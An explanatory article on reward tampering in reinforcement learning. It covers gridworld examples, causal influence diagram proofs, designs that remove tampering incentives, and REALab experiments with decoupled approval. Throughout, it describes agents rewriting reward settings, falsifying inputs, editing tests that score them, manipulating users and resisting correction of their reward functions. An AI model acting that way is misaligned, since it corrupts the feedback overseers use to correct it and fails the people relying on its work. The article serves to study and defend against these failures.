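# What the absence or presence of a tampering incentive tells us about a trained AI's behaviour

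## Reward tampering, training incentives and the question to be judged

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI system by trial and feedback. The system, which researchers call an agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. This produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each situation. Developers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots, and language models that write code and solve mathematical problems.

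In a textbook exercise, the reward comes from outside the world in which the agent acts, so the agent cannot interfere with it. In practice, a program calculates the reward from sensor data and often from people's ratings of the agent's behaviour. The program, the sensors and the people are all in the same world as the agent. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. The assistant can raise its ratings by being useful, but also by getting the user hooked on addictive games, because a hooked user has simpler preferences and is easier to satisfy.

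Reward tampering means influencing the process that produces the reward (its code, its inputs or the people who give feedback) in ways the designer did not intend. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. In the first, the agent changes the reward function, which is the rule that turns information about the world into a number, or corrupts the feedback that trains it. In the second, the agent leaves the rule alone but feeds it false information. For example, a hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

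This definition doesn't require the agent to want anything or to understand what it is doing. A clumsy robot that knocks a sensor out of place has also influenced its reward process. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish "active" tampering from a mere failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. They also point out that even an agent whose design creates no tampering incentive can corrupt its feedback through random exploration.

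### Tampering and gaming

Tampering differs from gaming a badly written reward, although people often call both "reward hacking". Kumar and colleagues describe an AI that manages an economy and earns reward for good economic indicators. Any list of indicators leaves out something that matters, and an AI that sacrifices what the list omits is gaming the reward. In that case, the measurements are accurate but measure the wrong things. An AI that influences the survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment stays the same is tampering.

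Gaming and tampering also need different remedies. DeepMind (2020) traced gaming, which it called "specification gaming", to a mistake in specifying the task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, so the designer has to write a better reward. A better reward does not help much if the agent can overwrite it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that even when a design removes every reason to tamper, the designer must still specify a good reward. A system with "no incentive to tamper" may therefore still game its reward.

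The line between gaming and tampering is blurry. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of tampering, but then classify falsifying inputs as a kind of gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction, between exploiting a flawed reward and exploiting bugs in the learning environment, and warns that the boundary is fuzzy. Coding tasks show the difficulty. A model that writes the expected answers straight into its program, so that the program passes the tests without solving the problem, is gaming the tests. If it edits the test file that scores it, it has changed the process that produces the reward, which is tampering under the definition used here.

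In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170% across four pairs of open-source models. This is good evidence that such training can make undesired, high-scoring behaviour more common. But specification gaming here includes any undesired action that scores well, so the result is evidence about tampering only to the extent that the models interfered with the scoring itself.

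### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

The example used throughout comes from Everitt and colleagues. The world is a grid containing an agent, one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent moves one cell at a time and pushes an object by walking into it. The designer wants diamonds, but not rocks, in the goal area.

The grid also has two tiles that control the reward, one for diamonds and one for rocks. Each has a setting of either plus one or minus one, which flips whenever the agent stands on the tile. At every step, the agent earns the diamond setting for each diamond in the goal area and the rock setting for each rock there. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, both settings become what the designer intended, plus one for diamonds and minus one for rocks. A wall blocks the direct route to the goal area. The short way around the wall crosses the user's tile, but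 the agent can take a longer route that avoids the tile.

At the start the settings are wrong, so that rocks earn reward and diamonds do not. The designer assumes that the agent will pass the user, have its reward corrected, and leave the two setting tiles alone. But the agent can avoid the user and keep the unintended reward, or it can step on a setting tile. One diamond and one rock in the goal area cancel out and earn nothing under the intended settings, but they earn two points at every step if both settings are plus one. An optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions that gets the highest expected reward in the setup as modelled) therefore turns both settings to plus one and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

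In a variant with false inputs, the agent and its reward function see only four cells near the agent, and the special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to that view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

Whether any of this counts as tampering depends on how the designer describes the grid. If the setting tiles were ordinary switches in a puzzle, flipping them would be good play. Everitt and colleagues say that the rules of the environment alone don't determine whether something is reward-function tampering, because the definition needs a statement of which parts make up the reward function and which conditions the designer was counting on. Anyone judging a claim about tampering should ask for that statement first.

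### Three claims about incentives and behaviour

Three claims about such a system are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence: that a diagram permits a tampering incentive, that a particular training setup rewards tampering, and that the trained policy tampers.

**A diagram can show that a tampering incentive is possible.** A causal influence diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, its utilities (here, rewards) and other variables, with arrows for what can affect what. In the gridworld's diagram, arrows lead from the agent's actions to the reward settings and from there to later rewards, so the agent could increase its reward by tampering. Whether it would depends on quantities that the arrows don't show. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent would gain nothing by changing a reward function that already gave the maximum reward in every state. The diagram would have the same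 arrows in that case. *Agent Incentives* (2021) sets out the formal notion behind such diagrams, the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its decision can change its utility by way of that variable.

**A particular training setup rewards tampering.** "Tampering incentive" here means that tampering is a means to higher reward under the setup's actual rewards and mechanics. Everitt and colleagues require that the agent can cause the event and that the event increases the reward the agent observes. The gridworld meets both conditions. Although they call the result an "instrumental goal", neither condition concerns what goes on inside the agent, and both could be established before training begins.

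**The trained policy tampers.** This claim is about how one particular trained policy behaves in one range of situations. One could check it in the gridworld by running the trained agent and watching where it walks. A trained policy need not be optimal, so someone who knows the best possible behaviour in a setup may still not know how the agent trained there behaves.

The researchers who developed the theory wanted incentives "to be predictive of agent behavior", as *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) states. But the definitions leave a gap between incentives and behaviour, in some cases explicitly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines one kind of incentive by the policy that a learning algorithm approaches in the limit, "setting aside questions of exploration and generalization".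 Both are a large part of the question of how a deployed system will behave, because exploration determines whether the agent encounters tampering during training, and generalization determines what it does in situations that training did not contain.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws a related distinction between intention and instrumental control incentives. Intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit from controlling some variable. A proof about the incentive can be correct without settling what the agent intends.

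### Misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains misgeneralization using two versions of a model that differ only in their learned parameters. Both perform well on the training data, but they behave differently on new data, and one behaves badly. Which version a developer gets depends on the built-in tendencies of the learning method and on accidents such as the random starting values. Misgeneralization is behaviour in new situations that departs from what the designer intended, although the feedback in training may have been correct.

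A model that departs from the intended behaviour sometimes breaks and does nothing coherent. The more worrying case is a model that keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, which Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. They use "goal" to describe the model's behaviour, and say the model need not contain an internal representation of a goal.

Reward misspecification is a different fault, in which the objective fails to capture what the designer wants, so a policy that pursues it faithfully does the wrong thing. The gridworld's initial reward is misspecified because it rewards the agent for rocks, and an agent that hauls rocks to the goal area has learned exactly what it was trained to do. Misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correctly specified, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the same system can have both faults.

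Misgeneralization could lead an agent to tamper with its reward even if tampering never earned anything in training. Suppose a designer trains an agent in grids where the reward is correct and the coloured tiles do nothing, but always happen to lie on the shortest way to the diamond. A policy of walking to the diamond and a policy of stepping on every coloured tile on the way there would earn the same reward, so training would not favour either. If the agent were then put in a grid where the tiles control the reward settings, the second policy would tamper. The case is contrived, and how often something like it happens is an empirical question, but the definitions do not rule it out.

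This may also explain why researchers classify tampering in two ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Everitt and colleagues say their focus is "solely on outer alignment", that is, on whether the training process rewards the right thing rather than on what the learned model ends up pursuing. Tampering can result from what training rewards or from how the model's learned goals generalize, and an analysis of incentives examines only the first.

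### What "stronger evidence" could mean

Suppose one team shows that its training design gives no incentive to tamper, and another shows that its design does give one. Is the first result stronger evidence about the trained policy than the second? The answer depends on what "stronger" means, which can reasonably be read in at least three ways.

It could mean that one finding is easier to prove than the other. Proving that an incentive exists takes only one example of tampering that increases reward, while proving that none exists requires ruling out every way that tampering of the named kind could do so. The second conclusion is also only as reliable as the description of the setup used in the proof.

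"Stronger" could also refer to how much a finding should change a reasonable person's estimate of how likely the trained policy is to tamper. Even an indisputable theorem about the setup might barely change that estimate if policies from incentive-free designs tamper about as often as others, or if nobody expected tampering anyway.

Or it could refer to coverage, meaning the range of agents, situations and kinds of tampering to which the finding applies. Everitt and colleagues hold that, from a tampering perspective, their designs are robust to arbitrary increases in the agent's capability. But they treat rewriting the reward function and falsifying its inputs as separate problems, each with its own design principles, so a proof about one does not carry over to the other.

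People who give more weight to an absent incentive argue that its absence still matters as agents become more capable. Uesato and colleagues say that whether a system tampers depends on both its capability and its incentives, and capability keeps rising. An agent that refrains only because it is too weak to tamper may start tampering when a stronger version arrives. But if tampering brings no extra reward, training has no way to reinforce it, however capable the agent becomes. Finding that an incentive exists seems less conclusive, because the agent may never discover the opportunity to tamper.

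The opposing intuition is that a demonstrated tampering incentive tells us more than the absence of one, because it identifies a definite pressure towards tampering, while its absence removes only one of several possible causes. Reward shapes a policy during training, but afterwards the policy acts on whatever it has learned and is not bound by what was rewarded. Not rewarding tampering also differs from penalising it. Uesato and colleagues concede this about their own method, decoupled approval, which gives feedback on an action sampled separately from the one the agent carries out. They write that when the evaluator takes no account of tampering, one cannot expect agents to actively avoid corrupting their feedback, only not to pursue it. They also leave open whether agents could have tampering incentives despite checks that prevent tampering in training.

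Much of the disagreement depends on how closely trained policies follow the incentives of their training. If the connection is loose, neither side automatically benefits, because the absence of a tampering incentive is then weaker evidence of good behaviour and its presence is weaker evidence of bad behaviour. There is no reason to assume that both inferences weaken by the same amount.

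## What a causal diagram proves about tampering incentives

Researchers who claim that a design gives an agent no incentive to tamper usually argue from a causal influence diagram. Such a diagram can prove that the incentive is absent in every setup it describes, but it cannot by itself prove that an incentive exists. Both results follow from a short theorem.

### Nodes, arrows and numbers

Everitt and colleagues draw the agent's decisions as squares, its utilities as diamonds, and all other variables, which they call chance nodes, as circles. A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the variable at the tail can affect the variable at the head. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the tail when it makes the decision. The arrows never form a loop.

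*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve its user's fitness. The recommendation is the decision and fitness is the utility. Fitness depends on calorie intake and physical activity, so both have solid arrows into it. The system cannot observe activity, but it sees the step count from a fitness tracker, so a solid arrow leads from activity to step count and a dotted one from step count to the recommendation.

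A graph consists only of nodes and arrows. A model adds the values that each variable can take and the probabilities that connect it to its direct causes, except that the decision has no probabilities until the agent adopts a policy. Many models can share the same graph. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the arrows from actions to reward settings and from those settings to later rewards belong to the graph, while the values +1 and −1, the number of rocks and the length of an episode (one run through the task) belong to the model.

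### The definition

*Agent Incentives* defines the instrumental control incentive for setups with a single decision. That decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the definition is less restrictive than it sounds.

Take some variable X, such as the reward settings, and suppose that the agent follows an optimal policy. Now imagine that X alone takes the value it would have had if the agent had made some other choice, d. The effects of this change spread to whatever depends on X, and everything else stays as it was. Write U for the agent's total utility, X(d) for the value that X would have had under d, and c for what the agent observes before deciding. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is a choice d for which

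E[U(X(d)) | c] ≠ E[U | c]

Here E is the expected value. The right side is the expected utility of the optimal policy, and the left side is the expected utility when the choice d has an effect only through X. If the two sides differ, the agent's decision affects its utility through X.

The condition requires only that the two sides differ, in either direction. An agent with such an incentive on its reward settings might gain by corrupting them, protecting them from change, or getting the user to correct them.

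### The path criterion and its proof

*Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram admits this incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forwards) from the decision through X to a utility. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one set of numbers compatible with its arrows produces that incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies the same criterion to the parts of an agent's environment that it calls "delicate".

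A missing path rules out the incentive, a property logicians call soundness, and the proof is short. If there is no path from the decision through X to a utility, then there is either no path from the decision to X or no path from X to a utility.

- If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent chooses. X(d) is simply X, and the two sides of the formula are equal.
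- If no path leads from X to a utility, then X may change, but the utility does not. The two sides are equal again.

This argument uses no particular numbers. Nor does it use the assumption that the policy is optimal.

Completeness is the converse claim that wherever a path exists, some set of numbers produces the incentive. The proof constructs an example in which every variable is either 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision at its start, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under the choice 0, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0. The two utilities differ, so the incentive exists in this model. No test that uses only the arrows can therefore do better, because any test that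 ruled out the incentive for more variables would be wrong about some of them.

### Why a diagram can show absence but not presence

If the diagram has no path from the agent's decision through X to its utility, the decision cannot change the utility by way of X under any policy or any set of numbers compatible with the diagram. If there is such a path, we know only that some compatible set of numbers yields an incentive.

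A real system has one particular set of numbers. A result that holds for every set therefore applies to that system, even if nobody knows what its numbers are. A result shown for at least one set may not apply, because the example in the completeness proof, which consists of copied zeros and ones, need not resemble any system that anyone has built. This is why Everitt and colleagues hold that a diagram can establish the absence of instrumental goals but "never their presence".

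The soundness proof covers every policy, so it applies to agents much more capable than today's. A more capable agent may find better policies, but none of them can gain reward through X as long as the diagram remains correct. This is the formal basis for the claim that incentive-free designs remain robust as agents become more capable.

A missing path also guarantees more than a calculation that finds no incentive in one model. Suppose an agent can earn ten points either by doing its task or by tampering, and can earn no more by doing both. Some optimal policies tamper and others don't. An instrumental control incentive on a variable X exists only if the decision matters through X under every optimal policy, so this agent has no such incentive on its reward function, although it could get full reward by tampering. If the path were missing, the agent could not earn anything by tampering.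 Readers who see a design described as having "no incentive" should therefore check whether the path is missing or whether a calculation has only shown that one optimal policy leaves the variable alone.

### What a missing arrow assumes

Every missing arrow is an assumption about the world. It matters where the path breaks, because the two possible breaks fail in different ways.

A designer can try to stop the agent from reaching the reward function, for example by isolating or encrypting the computer that calculates the reward. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from the agent's actions to the reward function. The proof then fails if the agent finds a route that the designer overlooked. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. Their example of an overlooked route is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player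 run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A diagram drawn from the rules of the game would have no arrow from the player's moves to the code that keeps the score.

The other option is to leave the reward function within reach but have the agent maximise something that tampering doesn't affect. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so a path to reward runs through those opinions. The path disappears if the system instead earns reward for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. But this works only if the predictions reflect the user's opinions before the system influenced them. Training the model on people whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted would bring the path back.

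Everitt, Ortega and colleagues discuss a proposal, called a counterfactual oracle, that uses both breaks in turn. A question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions could make a prediction come true by publishing it: if a respected system forecasts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may pull out and bankrupt it. In the proposed design, the operators toss a biased coin for each question. On heads, they read the answer and give a reward of zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the operators later reward the system according to whether it was right. For any one question, the answer can therefore affect the world or the reward, but not both.

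An older definition is still useful when a causal diagram may omit some of the ways an agent can influence a variable. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues originally said that an agent has an "intervention incentive" on any variable it would benefit from controlling, whether or not it can. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objected that this overstates what shapes an agent's policy. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, although it has no way to bring that about. The objection is right if the aim is to predict behaviour in a setup that the diagram describes correctly. But a designer who distrusts the diagram may want to know which variables an agent would exploit if it were ever able to influence them, and the older definition identifies those.

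Data sometimes cannot settle which arrows in a causal diagram are correct. *Agent Incentives* presents two diagrams of one situation, and X affects the utility directly in only one of them. Both diagrams fit the same probabilities under every policy, so no record of the agent's behaviour and rewards could tell them apart, but only the diagram with the extra arrow reveals the incentive on X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues likewise report in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. Checking a claim that an incentive is absent therefore requires examining how the system works, for example by finding out which program writes to which file. Fortunately, as *Agent Incentives* points out, many of the arrows follow directly from the designer's choices.

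### Filling in the numbers

Once we have the numbers, we can prove that an incentive exists, and in the gridworld this takes only simple arithmetic. At every step, each object in the goal area earns the reward currently set for its type, which starts at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. The table compares three plans once the agent has put the objects in place, assuming the goal area has room for all of them.

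| Plan | Diamond setting | Rock setting | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then collect the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and collect the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond setting and collect everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

An agent that passes the user and leaves the setting tiles alone, as the designer assumes, can earn at most 1 per step, or 100 over an episode of 100 steps. Suppose a tampering agent needs 30 steps to flip the diamond setting and push all three objects into place, and earns nothing in that time. It then earns 3 per step for the remaining 70 steps, or 210 in total. Because this plan earns more than any plan without tampering could, it shows that there is an incentive to tamper, and we don't need to work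 out the optimal policy. With the same 30 steps of preparation, the tampering plan earns more in any episode longer than 45 steps.

The formal definition leads to the same conclusion. Under an optimal policy in a long episode, all three objects end up in the goal area with both settings at +1, for a reward of 3 per step. If the agent had instead visited the user and kept off the setting tiles, the settings would have had different values. With those values and the objects left where they are, the reward would drop to 1 − 2 = −1. The agent's policy therefore affects its reward through the settings, so it has an instrumental control incentive on them.

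Different numbers can remove the reason to tamper while the diagram's arrows stay the same. If the episode is too short for the agent to flip a setting and then deliver anything, flipping it earns nothing. Tampering also gains nothing in the case mentioned earlier, where the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

That case also shows that the formal incentive is broader than a tampering incentive. If the reward was already at its maximum and a careless step could lower it by changing the reward function, the agent's choices would affect its reward through that function. The agent would then meet the definition of having an instrumental control incentive on the function, even though it would only have a reason to leave the function alone.

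### Agents that use their current reward function

The gridworld agent tampers because it adds up the rewards it will observe, including those from a reward function it has altered. Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy, current-reward-function optimization, to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for agents that can rewrite their own code. At each moment, the agent scores every future it imagines with the reward function it has now. A standard agent scores tomorrow's events with tomorrow's reward function, so it gains if it can make that function give higher rewards. Under Schmidhuber's proposal, changing tomorrow's function that way adds nothing to today's score, and the agent can't alter today's function because it was fixed before the agent acted.

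But if the reward function changes along the way, the agent's aims change too. It might push rocks into the goal area until its reward function is corrected, then clear them out to make room for the diamond. Its behaviour depends on whether it takes such changes into account when it plans.

**The change-planning agent** predicts that a new reward function would lead it to act differently later, and it evaluates those later actions by its current function. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency. In the diagram, a path leads from its present action to its next reward function, then to its next action, and then to the states that its current function scores. The agent therefore has an incentive to preserve its reward function. In the gridworld, an optimal agent of this kind avoids both the setting tiles and the user, and gathers rocks.

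That is still tampering by the gridworld's standard, because the agent is supposed to pass the user and have its reward corrected. The fact that such an agent's only incentive is to preserve its reward function should reassure us only if that function is already the right one.

**The change-ignoring agent** ("TI-ignoring") plans as if its present reward function would guide all its future actions, although those actions will actually follow whatever reward function it has at the time. No path in the diagram leads from its future reward functions to the rewards it is maximising, so it has no incentive to influence those functions in any direction. An optimal agent of this kind neither avoids the user nor touches the setting tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as the designer intended.

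Everitt and colleagues suggest that common learning algorithms may differ in how they treat changes. Some variants of SARSA, which learns the value of actions under the policy it is following, may naturally plan around changes. Q-learning, which learns the value of actions assuming the best action will follow, may naturally ignore them.

### The assumptions behind the verdicts

The verdict on the change-planning agent needs three assumptions, each of which corresponds to arrows missing from the diagram.

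- **Private:** the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect it. An agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate.
- **Uninformative:** the reward function carries no information about how the world works. This fails if, for example, the agent can learn something useful from the user's reaction when it alters the function.
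- **State-based:** the reward for a given moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, and not on which reward function the agent has then. A reward function that gave a bonus for keeping certain settings would violate this.

The proof for the change-ignoring agent requires only the private and state-based assumptions. The agent's plans do not account for later versions of itself observing the new reward function, so it has nothing to gain from any information that function contains.

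Everitt and colleagues admit that these assumptions may not hold fully in many contexts, and they recommend judging case by case how fully each one holds. The privacy assumption seems especially likely to fail for a system whose developers publish how they reward it, because other people and programs can then respond to the reward function directly.

### Uninfluenceable learning

Current-reward-function optimization keeps changes to the reward function out of the agent's score. Uninfluenceable learning instead lets the agent plan for these changes. It treats the reward function as something to learn from the user, and ensures that the agent's actions don't affect what it can expect to learn. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions of this approach.

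A **direct learning** agent maximises the reward function the user intends. It cannot observe this function, so it treats what the user says and does as evidence. The agent can interfere with the evidence, but this doesn't change what the user intended. The diagram has paths from the evidence to the reward, but all of them pass through the agent's later actions. The evidence can therefore benefit the agent only by informing those actions, so the agent's only incentive to influence it is to make it more informative. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

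A **counterfactual** agent maximises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Suppose the harmless policy in the gridworld is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent has learned how the user updates the reward settings, so it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, and it gathers diamonds. Flipping a setting tile in reality would not change what would have happened under that policy.

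The counterfactual agent needs the same three assumptions as the change-planning agent. The direct learning agent needs corresponding assumptions about the user's evidence: the evidence must not affect the world directly, the reward must not depend on it, and it must reveal nothing about how the world works.

These conclusions are weaker than the one for the change-ignoring agent, because an incentive to gather information remains. Gathering information is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about their preferences. In direct learning, the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how that reward relates to the user's behaviour. The designer has to specify the relation by hand, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A counterfactual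 agent can also ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy.

### A verdict covers only the variable it names

These results concern influence on the reward function or on the feedback that trains it, and none of them removes the incentive to falsify inputs. To address that incentive, Everitt and colleagues calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. In the gridworld variant with fake diamonds, an agent that saw the real diamond before covering its lens with pictures still has reason to keep track of the diamond's location, because the pictures may come off later. If the agent also ignores future changes to the model it uses to form its beliefs, it has no incentive to corrupt that model. This holds only if the reward function stays fixed, the model is private to the agent, and the reward function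 interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. If the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent could earn reward by entering them.

### What absence leaves open for an optimal agent

Even a correct proof about an optimal agent leaves two ways for the agent to interfere with its reward process.

An agent with no incentive to tamper may still be indifferent to tampering. If no path runs through the reward function, the agent gains nothing by that route from tampering, but it may not lose anything either. The change-ignoring agent does well in the gridworld partly because the short way around the wall to the rocks happens to cross the user's tile, where its reward function is corrected. If the designer moved the user out of the way, the same agent would walk past and go on collecting rocks, and the proof about its incentives would still hold. If there were two equally short routes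 and one crossed a setting tile, both would be optimal, and we could not tell from the theory which one the agent would take.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* gives a more realistic example of a tie between optimal policies. A recommender system earns one point if its user watches something, and the user watches anything that matches their taste or is addictive. The system can therefore earn the maximum score either by always matching the user's taste or by always showing addictive content. Someone who knows only that the system is optimal cannot tell whether it manipulates its user.

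The other way is through **side effects**, which the definition of the incentive deliberately excludes. *Agent Incentives* states that every optimal policy may affect X in the same way even when there is no incentive on X, for instance because X has no influence on the utility. Suppose the only corridor to the goal area in the gridworld runs across a setting tile. Every optimal change-ignoring agent would then flip the setting on its way through, although it had nothing to gain from doing so.

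*The Reasons that Agents Act* illustrates the same distinction with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys his neighbour Alice's car in the process. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The car's destruction is a side effect, because he would want to start the fire just as much if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The paper's path criterion for intention is the same as the one for instrumental control incentives, and no path runs from Alice's car to Bob's utility. The diagram correctly shows that Bob has no incentive to destroy the car, even though his fire destroys it.

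Carey and colleagues argue that the absence of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if an incentive on some other variable would lead the agent to make the same decisions. For example, an agent might earn reward for clearing faults on a server, where the quickest fix is a restart that also wipes the log of users' complaints. The log doesn't affect the agent's reward, so the agent has no incentive to wipe it, but every optimal policy still wipes it. To find such cases, a reviewer has to follow the arrows from the agent's decision to every variable it affects, including those with no path to the reward.

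## Testing designs that remove the incentive

A causal diagram can correctly describe a design but not the program that implements it. To check the program, researchers need an experiment that lets agents tamper and benefit from doing so, and that separately records the feedback the agents should have received. They also need a control agent that differs only in lacking the feature meant to remove the incentive. If the control doesn't tamper either, the experiment has not tested that feature.

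Two designs have both a formal analysis and experiments with trained agents. Decoupled approval, from 2020, stops an action from corrupting the feedback on that action. MONA, from 2025, removes the incentive to prepare for tampering that increases reward at a later step.

### How decoupled approval works

Uesato and colleagues assume a supervisor who gives each action an approval score based on how good it is, taking its later consequences into account. Because the score already covers those consequences, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest approval now. Training can therefore be myopic, meaning that it reinforces each action only by its immediate reward.

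Myopic training alone does not remove the tampering incentive. If an action corrupts the feedback channel and the agent then receives its score for that action through the same channel, training reinforces the action. Decoupled approval has the agent draw two actions from its policy, one to carry out and one to ask about. A training step goes like this:

1. The agent observes the state of the world, s.
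2. It draws an action a from its policy and, independently, a query k from the same policy.
3. It carries out a, which leads to a new state s′.
4. The supervisor scores k, and the agent receives that score plus any corruption present in s′.
5. Training adjusts the probability of k according to the score received.

In ordinary approval training, k is always the same as a. The rest of the procedure is identical.

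The proof that this removes the incentive relies on an assumption Uesato and colleagues call additive query-independent corruption. The score the agent receives must equal δ(s,k) + c(s′), where δ is the supervisor's true approval and c is an amount that depends on the new state but not on the query. A button that adds ten points to every score satisfies this, but an action that replaces every score with the same constant or raises only its own score does not. Uesato and colleagues concede that the assumption is too strong for many real settings.

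The smallest test environment shows why the method works. The agent has two actions, working and tampering. The supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step. An ordinary approval agent receives 1 when it works and 10 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that a decoupled agent currently chooses each action half the time. Whichever action it asks the supervisor about, there is an even chance that it has just tampered, so tampering adds 5 to the score on average. The agent therefore receives an average of 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about tampering, which is the same difference of 1 as in the supervisor's true scores.

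The general proof for policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust a policy's parameters directly, has the same structure. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s,k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k|s)]

Here π(k|s) is the probability that the policy picks k in state s, and ∇log π(k|s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make k more likely. The expression splits into two terms. The term with δ is the update the agent would get if tampering were impossible. In the other term, c(s′) depends on the action a, which the agent drew independently of k, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

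E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The second factor is always zero. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so changing the parameters can only make some actions more likely by making others less likely, and these changes cancel out on average. The corruption term is therefore zero, however large the corruption is.

This result is about the average update, and each individual update still contains the corruption, which makes learning noisier. Uesato and colleagues also cannot prove that a neural network trained this way reaches the best policy. They prove convergence for a version based on Q-learning, but only when the agent stores a separate value for every action in every state, which is feasible only in small environments.

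### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method with neural networks in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. REALab stores feedback in "registers", each of which represents a number as the distance between two blocks. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks. Moving one of them corrupts the feedback for a single step, and moving the other corrupts it for every later step. The researchers can compare the number the feedback program wrote to the register with the number the agent read from it.

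In the Unlock Door task, the agent moves around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The best plan is to gather the small apples first.

Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed numbers differed by more than 10.0 at any point. This threshold filters out small errors in the simulated physics, but it still counts episodes in which the agent knocks a register over by accident. So they also trained an agent that received its reward directly from the simulator and had nothing to gain by moving a register. 6% of its episodes still crossed the threshold, so we should expect a rate of about 6% from a competent agent with no tampering incentive.

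| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last column matters because an agent that stood still would not tamper either. The decoupled agents did the task nearly as well as the agent with secure reward.

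Comparing 78% with 6% overstates the effect of decoupling, because the standard agent also learned from task rewards instead of approval and maximised reward over the whole episode. In addition, the approval scores came from a network that the researchers had already trained on the secure reward, so the simulated supervisor's scores already reflected how to do the task. The ordinary approval agents are a better comparison because they had the same scores and the same myopic training as the decoupled agents, and differed only in receiving feedback on the action they carried out. Compared with them, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12% with Q-learning and from 18% to 6% with policy gradients. Most of the drop from 78% came from the switch to myopic training on approval.

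The approval agents' behaviour fits this reading. They gathered apples until their route took them next to a register, threw the register to get a high score, and then went back to the task. They did not seek out registers, so their tampering rate must depend partly on where the registers are. Uesato and colleagues warn against assuming that myopic training would help as much in other tasks.

A second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, could not show whether decoupling helps. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, but all the approval agents, decoupled or not, tampered in only 1% to 3%. The researchers had trained this task's simulated supervisor to penalise tampering, which may have been enough by itself to keep those rates low. Unlock Door is a harder test because its supervisor ignored tampering.

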